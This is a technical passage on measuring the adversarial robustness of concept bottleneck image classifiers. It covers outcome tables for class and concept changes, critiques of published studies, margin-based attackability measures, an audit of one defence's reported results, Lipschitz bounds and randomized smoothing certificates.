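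*RobustBlack* (2024) prefers the attack success rate because accuracy under attack depends partly on how accurate the model was before the attack. But the success rate can make a weak model look robust if the model gets only the easy images right. Suppose one model has a clean accuracy of 90% and the attack makes it misclassify 40% of the images it had right, while another starts at 60% and loses 20%. The attack has a lower success rate against the second model, but that model ends with only 48% of images right, compared with 54% for the first. Reporting clean accuracy with either measure avoids the problem.

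### Counting the class and the concepts together

For each attacked image, the class either stays the same or changes, and so does the list of active concepts. That gives four possible outcomes:

| | Concepts kept | Concepts changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Class kept** | Both kept | Only concepts changed |
| **Class changed** | Only class changed | Both changed |

Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, make a similar division and describe who could be harmed by each outcome. If a model rightly rejects a loan application but gives a false reason, the applicant will fix the wrong thing. If the predicted class is wrong and the explanation fits it, the explanation makes the mistake more convincing. If the predicted class is wrong but the explanation still fits the true class, an attentive user may notice the contradiction,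 unless the explanation is vague enough to fit both. A novice may miss any of these errors, but an expert most likely won't. In a self-driving car, nobody has time to read the explanation, so only the predicted class matters.

Consider two invented models, P and Q. An evaluator attacks both on the same 1,000 images, all of which both models classified correctly beforehand.

| Outcome | Model P | Model Q |
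|---|---|---|
| Both kept | 300 | 480 |
| Only concepts changed | 450 | 120 |
| Both changed | 230 | 380 |
| Only class changed | 20 | 20 |

P is more accurate than Q under attack (75% to 60%), but Q keeps both the class and the concepts on 48% of images, compared with 30% for P. The attack changed the concepts on 450 of the 750 images that P still classified correctly (60%), and on 120 of the 600 that Q still classified correctly (20%). A paper that reported only accuracy would recommend P, even to users who rely on its explanations, although the attack changes the explanation for most of P's correct answers.

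Reporting the two totals separately would not show how often a model keeps both the class and the concepts. P keeps the class on 75% of images and the concepts on 32%, so it could keep both on anywhere from 7% to 32% of images. Q keeps the class on 60% and the concepts on 50%, so it could keep both on anywhere from 10% to 50%. Because these ranges overlap, a reader could not tell which model keeps both more often.

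The 60% and 20% need to be compared with care because they describe different images. P keeps the class on 150 more images than Q does, and those may be difficult images whose concepts also change easily. Suppose the 750 images on which P keeps the class include all 600 on which Q does. Even if P's concepts changed on all 150 extra images, they would still have changed on 300 of the 600 shared ones, or 50%, compared with 20% for Q. The conclusion holds in this case, but it might not with a smaller gap, so it is better to compare the models on the images where both keep the class.

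Which model is preferable depends on how harmful a false explanation is compared with a wrong answer. If each wrong class counts as one unit of harm and each changed explanation of a right answer counts as $h$ units, P's total harm is $250 + 450h$ and Q's is $400 + 120h$. Q is the better choice when $h$ is above $150/330$, or about 0.45, and P is better when $h$ is below that.

Concept predictions that stay the same under attack may have been wrong before the attack, so the evaluator should report clean concept accuracy with the table. The evaluator should also decide in advance how many flips count as a change. With 112 concepts, requiring every one to stay the same may leave the "both kept" cell nearly empty, so a limit such as "no more than two flips" can be more informative.

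### When only the class changes

If the head receives only the thresholded concepts, each a 0 or a 1, the "only class changed" cell must be zero, because the head has to return the same class when the list of active concepts is unchanged. A nonzero count means there is an error in the test or in the description of the model. The evaluator may be using a different threshold from the head, the class may depend on a path that bypasses the concepts, or the model may be behaving randomly, for instance because someone left a training-time noise layer on.

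This guarantee doesn't hold for a head that takes continuous scores as input. Suppose "black wings" has a weight of 2 for class A, "long tail" has a weight of 2 for class B, and nothing else affects the prediction. If "black wings" scores 0.9 and "long tail" scores 0.6, the model predicts A. If an attack swaps the two scores, the model predicts B, although both concepts are still active. With thresholded inputs, the head would receive 1 for both concepts before and after the attack.

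The concept-preserving attack of Opsahl and Antun put 57.4% of correctly classified bird images in this cell. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) describes the same failure outside image recognition, with an attack that forces a chosen class while keeping the explanation close to the original. The paper challenges the assumption in auditing that a stable explanation implies a stable decision.

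Thresholding the concepts removes this failure but can reduce accuracy. When Opsahl and Antun rounded the concept predictions on birds, the ordinary CBM became substantially less accurate. Their hybrid models lost hardly any accuracy, but those models have a connection that bypasses the concepts, so the class can still change without any concept changing. Rounding also does not necessarily make the class harder to change. In an ordinary CBM, an attacker now has to flip a concept to change the class, so some successful attacks move from "only class changed" to "both changed", where the user has a chance of noticing.

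### One attack for each outcome

A four-cell table describes one attack. Each image is counted in exactly one cell, so an attack that puts more images in one cell leaves fewer for the others. But different perturbations of the same image could change only its class, only its concepts, or both, so no single attack can show the worst case for every cell.

The error can be large. On birds, Opsahl and Antun's dedicated attack changed only the class more than three times as often as ordinary PGD did. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, an attack on the class erased almost no concepts.

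The solution is to run a separate attack for each kind of damage, with the same budget, and report each success rate by itself. These rates describe different perturbed images, so they can add up to more than 100% and don't belong in one four-cell table. The table can still show what a particular attack does.

"Both kept" needs different treatment because its worst case is the smallest number. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends combining attacks image by image, counting an image as broken if any attack breaks it. Likewise, an image should count as "both kept" only if no attack changes its class or its concepts. Suppose a second attack on model P changes the class or concepts of 100 of the 300 images that kept both under the first attack. Then at most 20% of the images are robust in both respects, not 30%. Combining attacks this way also avoids the unhelpful finding that P is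 better against one attack and Q against another.

### Does a bottleneck make the class more robust?

One study, *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness* (Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues, 2024), reports that it can. The researchers compared sequential and joint CBMs with a standard convolutional network (CNN) on images of birds and handwritten digits. They used PGD to alter the pixels and change the predicted class, and measured accuracy under attack.

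| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Birds, no attack | CNN most accurate |
| Birds, budgets of 0.0005 to 0.001 | CNN most accurate |
| Birds, budget of 0.005 | Sequential CBM 10.7 points above the CNN and 9.03 above the joint CBM |
| Digits, budgets above 0.1 | Sequential CBM 3.67 points above the CNN and 2.15 above the joint CBM |
| Birds, after training on attacked images | CNN about 9% above the CBMs |
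| Digits, after training on attacked images | CNN slightly ahead |

The curves for birds cross, so testing only a budget of 0.001 would have led to the opposite conclusion from testing only 0.005. All the budgets for birds are small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.005 is little more than one of the 255 grey levels.

The evidence for the sequential CBM's advantage also comes from a single type of attack. Rasheed and colleagues tried two others, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack and DeepFool, which searches for the nearest boundary between classes, but only on models that had already trained on attacked images. In those tests, the CNN did better against both attacks on birds, while on digits the better model varied with the attack and the budget. Masked gradients could therefore still explain the sequential CBM's advantage, and running the other two attacks on the original models would help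 to settle this.

They explain the advantage by arguing that a bottleneck filters out irrelevant variation in the image. They define vulnerability as the size of the output's gradient with respect to the image, split the CBM into a concept network and a head, and conclude that the gradient must be smaller than a CNN's because the concept network discards irrelevant variation. This assumes what it is meant to prove. The algebra applies equally to the CNN, which they split into the same two parts with identical architectures. The narrowness of the concept layer can't explain the result either, since the CNN's middle layer is apparently just as narrow. The models differ in their training, and the sequential CBM may benefit from concept labels, from training its two parts separately, or from both.

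Adding more concepts does not always make a model more robust. On digits, Rasheed and colleagues gradually added concepts such as closed loops and intersecting lines. The CNN had the lowest accuracy under attack throughout, but the joint CBM did about as poorly until the fourth addition. Its accuracy then jumped above the sequential CBM's, and rose and fell as more concepts were added. Rasheed and colleagues conclude that some concepts help more than others.

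Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, found that an attacker can easily corrupt a CBM's concepts. Their experiments can't show that bottlenecks reduce robustness, although they are often cited as evidence for this, because the attacks hold the class fixed and there is no classifier without a bottleneck to compare with. Every successful attack therefore falls in the "only concepts changed" cell. The other study measured accuracy under attack, which is the sum of that cell and "both kept". Both findings would hold for a model like P, which has higher accuracy than its rival but whose concepts change on most of the images it classifies correctly.

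### Attacks through an image generator

To resolve the disagreement, Zhang and colleagues directly compare a standard ResNet-50 classifier with a post-hoc CBM built on the same network, giving both the same generated pictures. They keep only pictures on which the two models agree and treat the shared prediction as the correct label. Both models therefore start with 100% accuracy, and each model's flip rate equals its attack success rate.

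Selecting pictures on which both models agree makes the comparison clean, but the models may give the same wrong answer for a generated bird. This selection probably also removes many borderline pictures, on which predictions change most easily.

The table shows how often each model's predicted class changed under random latent noise and random imposed flips, together with the average L2 change in the CBM's concept scores ("score change").

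| Perturbation | CUB: standard | CUB: CBM | CUB: score change | RIVAL-10: standard | RIVAL-10: CBM | RIVAL-10: score change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, limit 0.05 | 27.1% | 31.4% | 1.28 | 0% | 0% | 0.48 |
| Noise, limit 0.1 | 42.2% | 46.6% | 1.59 | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Noise, limit 0.3 | 74.6% | 76.6% | 3.26 | 0% | 0% | 1.28 |
| Noise, limit 0.8 | 92.6% | 93.2% | 4.84 | 0.02% | 0.02% | 1.93 |
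| 1 imposed flip | 42.7% | 45.0% | 1.87 | 0% | 0% | 1.84 |
| 2 imposed flips | 58.4% | 60.9% | 2.57 | 0.07% | 0.08% | 2.28 |
| 5 imposed flips | 77.7% | 80.1% | 3.61 | 0.72% | 0.73% | 3.14 |
| 10 imposed flips | 90.0% | 90.4% | 4.46 | 6.22% | 6.13% | 5.20 |

On birds, the CBM changes its answer slightly more often in every row, but the gap is never more than 4.4 percentage points, and only the gap at five flips remains statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The dataset affects how often the answer changes far more than the model does. One imposed flip moves the CBM's scores almost equally on both datasets, by 1.87 and 1.84, yet it changes the class on 45% of bird pictures and on none of the RIVAL-10 pictures. One attribute rarely decides between a truck and a frog, which differ in many ways, but it may be nearly the only difference between two species of sparrow. RIVAL-10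 is so easy here that it is almost useless for comparing the models' robustness.

#### Deliberate attacks

Random perturbations give an average, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a gradient attack, one of the components of AutoAttack, through the generator and the classifier together. These are the accuracies under attack on generated birds:

| Where the attack enters | Budget | Standard | CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
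| Latent code | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| Latent code | 0.03 | 8% | 23.5% |
| Generator's concepts | 0.01 | 72% | 60.5% |
| Generator's concepts | 0.03 | 44% | 41% |

The CBM resists the latent attack better and the concept attack worse, but the sizes of these gaps should be read with some caution. Every percentage is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests 200 pictures, so the 3-point gap in the last row would come from about six of them. The gaps of 15.5 and 11.5 points are less likely to be due to chance.

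The latent result is the opposite of the one for random noise, under which the CBM changed its answer more often. Both results could be correct if the CBM has class boundaries nearby in many directions, so that random noise often crosses one, while the standard classifier has even closer boundaries in a few directions that only an attacker would find. But masked gradients in the CBM could also explain the latent result, and a transferred or gradient-free attack would help to check this.

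Zhang and colleagues attribute the CBM's weakness against concept attacks to its bottleneck, which they call a new attack interface. Their experiment doesn't test this. The attack changes the concepts inside the generator, which then produces an image for both classifiers. It doesn't directly change the CBM's own concept layer, so a standard classifier is just as exposed. The result shows that the CBM is more sensitive to images altered in this way, perhaps because it relies more heavily on the attributes the attack changes.

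#### Do the results explain the disagreement?

Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier studies disagreed because they measured different outputs and used different kinds of perturbation. The example of model P shows that they are right about the outputs.

The second half of the reconciliation doesn't fit the earlier studies. Rasheed and colleagues and Sinha and colleagues both attacked pixels, not a latent code or a generator's concepts, so the kind of perturbation can't explain why their findings differ. The models also differ, since the new experiments use a post-hoc CBM on a frozen network, whereas both earlier studies trained their concept layers on concept labels from the images. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to CBMs trained end to end and do not replace tests with pixel attacks. The reconciliation also leaves out the reversal after training on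 attacked images, when the CNN overtook the CBMs even though the output and the kind of perturbation stayed the same.

A more direct test would attack the pixels of one CBM and one standard classifier, then report the four outcomes for the CBM next to the standard classifier's accuracy. A second attack, aimed at the CBM's concepts, would show how much damage the attack on its class prediction had missed. If the CBM were more accurate than the standard classifier under attack, but most of the answers it still got right came with changed concepts, both earlier findings would hold for the same model.

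### When the new class is the right answer

The flip rates for generated pictures have a more basic problem, because a bird with five of its 15 attributes changed may belong to another species.

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) distinguish three definitions of a successful attack, in which the new prediction differs from the old prediction, from the true class of the original image, or from the true class of the altered image. For an accurate classifier and a tiny perturbation, the three definitions give nearly the same results, because the altered image still shows the same thing. With five imposed flips, they can give different results. The prediction flip rate uses the first definition, so a classifier that predicted "crow" for every image would have a perfect flip rate of zero.

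The CBM's slightly higher flip rate on birds could be a strength, because the flip rate can't distinguish extra mistakes from better detection of real changes. Flips under large latent noise are ambiguous for the same reason, since that noise also flips several of the generator's concepts.

To find out, someone who knows birds has to look at a sample of the altered pictures and label them again. Suppose an expert examines 100 and the classifier responds as follows:

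| What the altered picture shows | Pictures | Prediction changed | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original species | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Another known species | 25 | 20, of which 18 correctly | 7 |
| No known species | 35 | 25 | Undefined |

The flip rate is 55%, but the classifier makes 17 errors (26%) on the 65 pictures that have a correct answer. In five of those errors, it wrongly kept its old answer, which the flip rate counts as a success. The count in the last row may be large in practice, because switching attributes at random will often produce a bird that doesn't exist. No species name is correct for such a picture, so the evaluator should report these cases separately and leave them out of any accuracy figure.

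## Measuring the smallest change that alters the class

The measures so far assess the damage done by a given attack. An evaluator can also calculate the smallest change in the concept scores that would alter the predicted class. For a linear head, a short formula gives the exact answer. But the result depends on the scale of the scores, and an attacker may be able to cause a large change in the concept scores with only a small change to the image.

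### The distance to a class boundary

Let $s$ be the concept vector, $c$ the predicted class and $j$ a rival class. A linear head has a weight vector $w$ and a bias $b$ for each class, so the lead of $c$ over $j$ is

$$m_j = (w_c - w_j)\cdot s + b_c - b_j.$$

If the scores change by $\delta$, the lead changes by $(w_c - w_j)\cdot\delta$. A change of a given length reduces the lead fastest when it points directly against $w_c - w_j$, and the reduction is then its length times $\|w_c - w_j\|_2$. The shortest change that brings the lead to zero therefore has length

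$$\mathrm{dist}_j = \frac{m_j}{\|w_c - w_j\|_2}.$$

The smallest of these values over all rival classes is the distance to the nearest boundary. In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) prove a more general bound and show that it is exact for linear classifiers.

In the five-concept model, class A leads B by 1.4, and the difference between their weights is $(2, -2, 0, 0, 0)$, with a norm of $\sqrt{8} = 2.83$. The distance to the boundary with B is therefore $1.4/2.83 = 0.495$. For C, the lead is 1.9 and the norm is $\sqrt{10} = 3.16$, which gives a distance of 0.601. The nearest point on the boundary with B has "black wings" at 0.55 instead of 0.9 and "curved beak" at 0.55 instead of 0.2. A and B tie there at 1.8, so the change must be slightly larger to alter the class.

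The attack in the five-concept table moved the scores by 0.45, which is less than 0.495, so it could not have changed the class in any direction. The distance to B fell by only 0.247, because the changes to "long tail" and "white belly" don't affect A's lead over B. *Dynamics to decision* (2026) similarly separates the total change in a hidden layer from the part that affects the classifier's output.

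Other norms need a different divisor. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the general rule, which yields these distances for the five-concept model:

| Size of the change | Divide the lead by | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | L2 norm of the weight difference | 0.495 | 0.601 |
| L-infinity (largest single change) | Sum of its absolute values | 0.350 | 0.317 |
| L1 (sum of absolute changes) | Its largest absolute value | 0.700 | 0.950 |

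B is the nearest class in L2, but C is nearest in L-infinity, because four concepts affect A's lead over C and only two affect its lead over B. An evaluator who checks only the runner-up can therefore miss the nearest boundary.

The formula also covers some heads that don't look linear. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (Zhang, Barry and Brandao, 2025) gives each class a prototype of zeros and ones, and predicts the class whose prototype is closest to the concept scores in L1 distance. For scores between 0 and 1, each term $|s_k - p_k|$ is either $s_k$ or $1 - s_k$, so the difference between two classes' distances is linear in the scores. In one of the paper's examples, the scores are 1.4 away from the nearest prototype. If a rival prototype differs from it in two concepts and is 1.8 away, with a weight difference of 2 for one concept and −2 for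 the other, the boundary is only $0.4/\sqrt{8} = 0.14$ away.

When the head has hidden layers, DeepFool approximates it linearly at the current point, moves to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the class changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that this greedy method may not find the smallest change.

### Attackability and its average

Sridhar calls the reciprocal of this distance attackability:

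$$A(s) = \frac{1}{\|\delta_{\min}\|_2 + 10^{-8}}.$$

The tiny constant only prevents division by zero. In the five-concept model, attackability is $1/0.495 = 2.02$. A higher value means a smaller change can alter the class.

For a single image, the reciprocal contains the same information as the distance, but an average over images does not. If the distances are $r_1, \ldots, r_n$, the reciprocal of the mean attackability is

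$$\frac{n}{\sum_i 1/r_i},$$

which is the harmonic mean of the distances. Small distances dominate it. Suppose one model has nine images at a distance of 1 and one at 0.01. Its average distance is 0.90, but its mean attackability is 10.9, and the reciprocal of that is only 0.092. A second model with all ten images at 0.1 scores slightly better on attackability, although nine of the first model's images are ten times further from a boundary.

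An image exactly on a boundary has an attackability of 100 million. CUB has 5,794 test images, so one such image would raise the mean by about 17,000. The mean would then depend on that single image and on the constant in the denominator.

*Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (2023) uses thresholds instead of a reciprocal. It counts an image as attackable if the smallest successful perturbation is below one threshold, and as robust if that perturbation is above a second, larger threshold. A single extreme image has little effect on the share of images below a threshold. Plotting that share against the threshold gives more information, and the median and quartiles summarise the curve well. The evaluator should compute all of these on correctly classified images and, as with flip rates, report clean accuracy beside them.

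### The same predictions at ten times the distance

Multiplying every concept score in the five-concept model by 10 and dividing every weight by 10 leaves the class scores unchanged, at 2.5 for A, 1.1 for B and 0.6 for C. But the norm of the weight difference between A and B falls to 0.283, so the distance to B rises to 4.95 and the attackability falls to 0.202. By these measures the model has become ten times more robust, although it classifies every image as before.

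*Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem for hidden layers of ordinary networks. The problem applies directly to post-hoc CBMs, where the length of each concept direction can be arbitrary, and to heads that take logits as input. A sigmoid prevents such rescaling of the concept scores by keeping them between 0 and 1. Rescaling the class scores is harmless because it leaves the distance unchanged. For example, doubling all the head's weights and biases doubles both the lead and the norm of the weight difference.

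Jiang and colleagues correct for scale by dividing the distance by the square root of the total variance, which is the sum of the coordinates' variances over the data. If each of the five concepts has a standard deviation of 0.3, the divisor is 0.67 and the corrected distance to B is 0.74. Multiplying the scores by 10 does not change the corrected distance.

This correction only works when all concepts share the same scaling factor. Suppose that only "black wings" is multiplied by 10, with its weight divided by 10. The predictions again stay the same, but the distance to B becomes 0.70 and the divisor becomes 3.06, so the corrected distance falls from 0.74 to 0.23. For concept layers, it is safer to standardise each concept separately:

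$$\frac{m_j}{\sqrt{\sum_k \sigma_k^2\,(w_{c,k} - w_{j,k})^2}}.$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of concept $k$ on clean images. The example gives 1.65 standard deviations, whatever the scale of each concept. The earlier caution about concepts with a tiny spread still applies, because they add almost nothing to the denominator even if their weights in the head are large.

Raw distances can mislead in practice too. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) compares networks that turn tissue images into vectors. Two of them have nearly the same typical distances, 0.14 and 0.13, but their scale-free robustness scores are 0.26 and −0.30. The paper warns that a ranking by raw distance would largely reflect the geometry of the networks' vectors.

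### Counting flips instead of measuring distance

A user may care more about how many concepts have to flip before the class changes. That number can differ greatly between two heads with the same L2 distance. Suppose the predicted class leads by 0.5 and every concept score is either 0.1 or 0.9. In one head, a single concept has a weight difference of 1. In the other, 100 concepts each have a weight difference of magnitude 0.1. The vector of weight differences has a norm of 1 in both heads, so both distances are 0.5.

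| | One important concept | 100 minor concepts |
|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shortest change | One score moves by 0.5 | 100 scores each move by 0.05 |
| Flips caused by that change | 1 | 0 |
| Fewest flips that change the class | 1 | 7 |

The last row assumes that a flip replaces $s$ with $1 - s$, and that every concept supports the predicted class until it flips. Each flip in the second head then lowers the lead by 0.08, so six flips are not quite enough to change the class. The heads look equally robust by L2 distance. The second head looks more robust by flip count, although an attacker can change its class without flipping any concept.

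Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, show how to find the fewest flips for a linear classifier with two classes and yes-or-no inputs. The same steps work for several classes:

1. Pick a rival class and calculate how much each possible flip would reduce the lead over it.
2. Sort the flips by that reduction and apply them from the largest down until the lead disappears.
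3. Repeat for every other rival and take the smallest count.

With 200 classes, this takes 199 sorts per image, and the result is exact because flips in a linear head don't interact. The greedy search described earlier, which tracks the margin over whichever class is currently second, isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change. In the five-concept model, changing the class to B takes only the "black wings" flip, while changing it to C takes two. For networks with hidden layers, Barceló and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

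The generator experiments don't settle which measure predicts class changes better, because Zhang, Hu and colleagues counted flips in the generator but measured L2 in the classifier. A fair comparison would use the same concept layer for both measures.

#### Keeping the scores between 0 and 1

The distance formula allows any real numbers as scores. If the concept layer ends in a sigmoid, the nearest boundary point may be one that the layer can't produce. For example, suppose a head with two concepts has a lead of $s_1 + s_2 - 0.5$, and an image has scores of 0.9 and 0.1. The lead is 0.5, and the formula gives a distance of 0.354 to the nearest boundary point, $(0.65, -0.15)$. Clipping the negative score to zero leaves a lead of 0.15, so the class doesn't change. The nearest valid boundary point is $(0.5, 0)$, at a distance of 0.412.

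*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) uses an exact method for this problem that takes little longer than sorting the coordinates. The method also detects when no valid boundary point exists. If the lead in the example were $s_1 + s_2 + 0.5$, it could never fall below 0.5, yet the unconstrained formula would still return a distance of 1.06. An evaluator should count such images separately instead of including the distance to an unreachable point in the average.

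### Auditing the SPECTRA results

Sridhar (2026) proposes a defence called SPECTRA, which adds a stability penalty with weight $\lambda_s$ to the training loss. Its abstract reports that the smallest successful perturbation grew from 0.46 to over 4,200, while accuracy stayed within 2.2% of the baseline. These are the results for different values of $\lambda_s$, with the reciprocal of attackability added:

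| $\lambda_s$ | Accuracy | Attackability | Reported "relative perturbation norm" | 1 / attackability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 2.196 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 0.004 | 77.3% | 1.736 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 0.075 | 73.3% | 1.189 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 0.079 | 70.7% | 0.507 | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 0.070 | 14.30 | 14.3 |
| 0.092 | 60.2% | 0.004 | 236.07 | 222 to 286 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 0.000 | 4,249.58 | Over 2,000 |
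| 0.300 | 54.9% | 0.000 | 49,129,937 | Over 2,000 |
| 1.000 | 46.0% | 0.000 | 36,764,692 | Over 2,000 |

The ranges in the last column allow for rounding. Each value in one robustness column is the reciprocal of the value in the other, so the two columns report the same measurement and their agreement is not independent confirmation. If attackability is an average over images, the norm column is the harmonic mean of the per-image norms. An ordinary mean would equal the reciprocal of attackability only if every image were equally far from a boundary.

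The abstract also combines results from two different models. The model with a norm above 4,200 has an accuracy of 61.6%, which is 10.6 points below the baseline. The loss of about two points comes from the model with $\lambda_s = 0.083$, whose norm is 14.30. That would still be 31 times the baseline norm, but far from a factor of 9,000. The baseline also isn't the most accurate model in the table. The model Sridhar recommends loses 7.1 points compared with the one at $\lambda_s = 0.004$.

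#### Distances that are too large

Sridhar uses the 312 attributes of CUB as concepts. If every score lies between 0 and 1, no two concept vectors can be more than $\sqrt{312} = 17.66$ apart. If the head also predicts at least two classes for vectors in that range, every image has a class boundary within 17.66 of its concept vector. A model with 61.6% accuracy on 200 species predicts more than one class, so its nearest-boundary distance can't be 4,200.

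If the concept scores are between 0 and 1, 14.30 is also too large to be the average nearest-boundary distance over the test set. A straight line between two concept vectors with different predicted classes is at most 17.66 long. It has to leave the first class's region and enter the second's, so the two images' distances to their nearest boundaries add up to at most 17.66. At 70.2% accuracy on roughly balanced species, no class can receive more than about 30% of the predictions. Because this is less than half, the images can be paired so that the two in each pair have different predictions. The average distance is therefore at most 8.83, and the harmonic mean can't be higher than the average.

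Several explanations remain open:

- The scores may not be limited to the range from 0 to 1. Training could then have increased the distances just by increasing the scale of the scores.
- The reported norm may belong to a longer edit than the shortest one, for example an edit towards a fixed target class.
- "Relative" may mean that Sridhar divided the norm by some other quantity. DeepFool's relative measure divides by the norm of the input, for instance. But the attackability column would need the same division to remain the reciprocal.
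- The average may cover only some images, since Sridhar describes it as the mean over successful perturbations. This could explain 14.30 but not 4,200, which is too large for even one image.

The first explanation may not fit SPECTRA's sparsity loss, which fell from 0.95 at $\lambda_s = 0$ to 0.39 at 0.1. If that loss measures the size of the scores, as sparsity penalties often do, the scores shrank, which would usually bring the boundaries closer. An evaluator could settle the question of scale with the range of the scores and the typical distance between two clean concept vectors. Ruling out the other explanations would require each image's distance and a check that the edited vector is valid and changes the class.

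#### The pseudoinverse doesn't give the shortest edit

To move an image into a target class, an attacker has to make that class score at least as high as every other class, which gives one inequality for each other class. Sridhar solves these constraints with a pseudoinverse, a generalised matrix inverse that returns the shortest solution to a set of equations. If the constraints are linearly independent, the solution satisfies all of them, but as equalities, so every other class ties with the target, including classes that already scored far below it.

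In the five-concept model with B as the target, the pseudoinverse changes the scores by $(-0.5, 0.2, -0.15, 0.15, 0.3)$. All three classes then score 1.35. The edit has a length of 0.652, compared with 0.495 for the shortest one, because it unnecessarily raises C from 0.6 to 1.35.

With 200 classes, 199 rivals have to tie with the target, and the excess can be much larger. If two rivals have almost the same weights but different biases, making them tie can take a very large edit, which could account for some of the reported norms. A vocabulary of 112 concepts also allows at most 112 independent constraints, so with 200 classes the pseudoinverse may return a compromise that violates some of the constraints. An exact solver for the inequalities avoids both problems.

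### From concept distance to image distance

An attacker who can only alter the image needs a perturbation that moves the concept scores far enough. The link between the two distances is the Lipschitz constant $L$ of the concept layer, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in the image:

$$\|g(x + \delta) - g(x)\|_2 \leq L\,\|\delta\|_2.$$

If the scores have to move by at least $r$ to change the class, the image therefore has to change by at least $r/L$. Sridhar includes this bound, which holds for any CBM whose head receives only the concept scores. The bound doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, because multiplying them by 10 multiplies both $r$ and $L$ by 10. A defence that increases $r$ therefore raises the bound only if $L$ grows by a smaller factor.

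In practice, the bound is often too small to be useful because $L$ is hard to estimate. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) review the estimation methods in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. The simplest method multiplies together the largest possible magnification of each layer, and *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) warns that this product can be overly conservative. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) computed an approximate version of the product for a collection of ResNet-18 image networks, and its standard deviation across them was 1.22 million. If $L$ were one million, the distance of 0.495 in the five-concept model would guarantee only that the image has to change by at least about 0.0000005 to alter the class. Changing one pixel value by a single grey level changes the image by 0.004, nearly 8,000 times as much.

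Tighter estimates of the Lipschitz constant give a larger bound. Luo and colleagues show that the sigmoid's constant is 1/4, whereas some earlier work used 1. Using 1/4 makes the bound four times larger for a concept layer that ends in a sigmoid. Hein and Andriushchenko estimate the constant only near the image in question, and their local constants were up to eight times smaller than global ones. Such estimates can give guaranteed radii, which the next section covers.

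Sridhar also states a theorem that goes further than the Lipschitz bound. According to this theorem, a larger distance in concept space always means a larger distance in image space. A simple concept layer with two inputs disproves it:

$$h(x_1, x_2) = (x_1,\; 0.1\,x_2).$$

| Required change in concepts | Its length | Required change in input | Its length |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 1)$ | 1 | $(0, 10)$ | 10 |
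| $(1.1, 0)$ | 1.1 | $(1.1, 0)$ | 1.1 |

The second change is longer in concept space but about nine times shorter in the input. The Lipschitz bound still holds, because $L$ is 1 here and each input change is at least as long as the concept change it produces. The theorem fails because a concept layer can respond strongly to some changes and weakly to others, and $L$ describes only the strongest response. A defence could therefore push the boundaries further away in concept space and still make the model easier to fool with an altered image.

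Sridhar shows two attacked bird photographs on which the undefended model changes its answer and the SPECTRA model doesn't, but two examples aren't enough to establish how often this happens. A better test directly measures the smallest change to the image that alters the class. A first estimate of its size is the lead divided by the norm of the lead's gradient with respect to the pixels. This gradient accounts for both the concept layer and the head. The estimate is accurate only if the model is close to linear over a change of that size.

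A successful attack on the image gives an upper limit on the true distance, and $r/L$ gives a lower limit. A weaker attack gives a looser upper limit. On GoogLeNet, an image classifier without a concept layer, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's norm, whereas those from a method that takes a single gradient step averaged 4.7%. Using only the single-step method would have overestimated the distance by a factor of about 25.

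## Certifying robustness to concept flips

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size, called the certified radius, changes the model's prediction. Failed attacks can't prove this, because a stronger attack might still succeed. A model may be robust even where a method can't certify it.

For a small vocabulary, trying every combination of concept flips can prove that a classifier is robust, but this search is impractical for a large vocabulary and impossible for changes to an image. Randomized smoothing avoids the search by replacing the classifier with a version that is easier to reason about.

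### Voting over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, set out the standard method. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common class. A small perturbation only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote shares by much. To certify an image, they proceed as follows:

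1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify a new and larger set of copies, 100,000 by default, and count the candidate's votes.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's true vote share, with a 0.1% chance of error.
4. If the bound is above one half, convert it into a radius. Otherwise, abstain.

The second set has to be new because the winner of a small vote tends to have an inflated share in that vote.

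Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the top class's share and $p_B$ an upper bound on the share of every other class. The certified radius is

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A perturbation of L2 length $d$ can lower $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ by at most $d/\sigma$ and raise $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ by at most the same amount, so the top class keeps its lead as long as $d$ is below $R$. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is $0.05 \times (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.128$.

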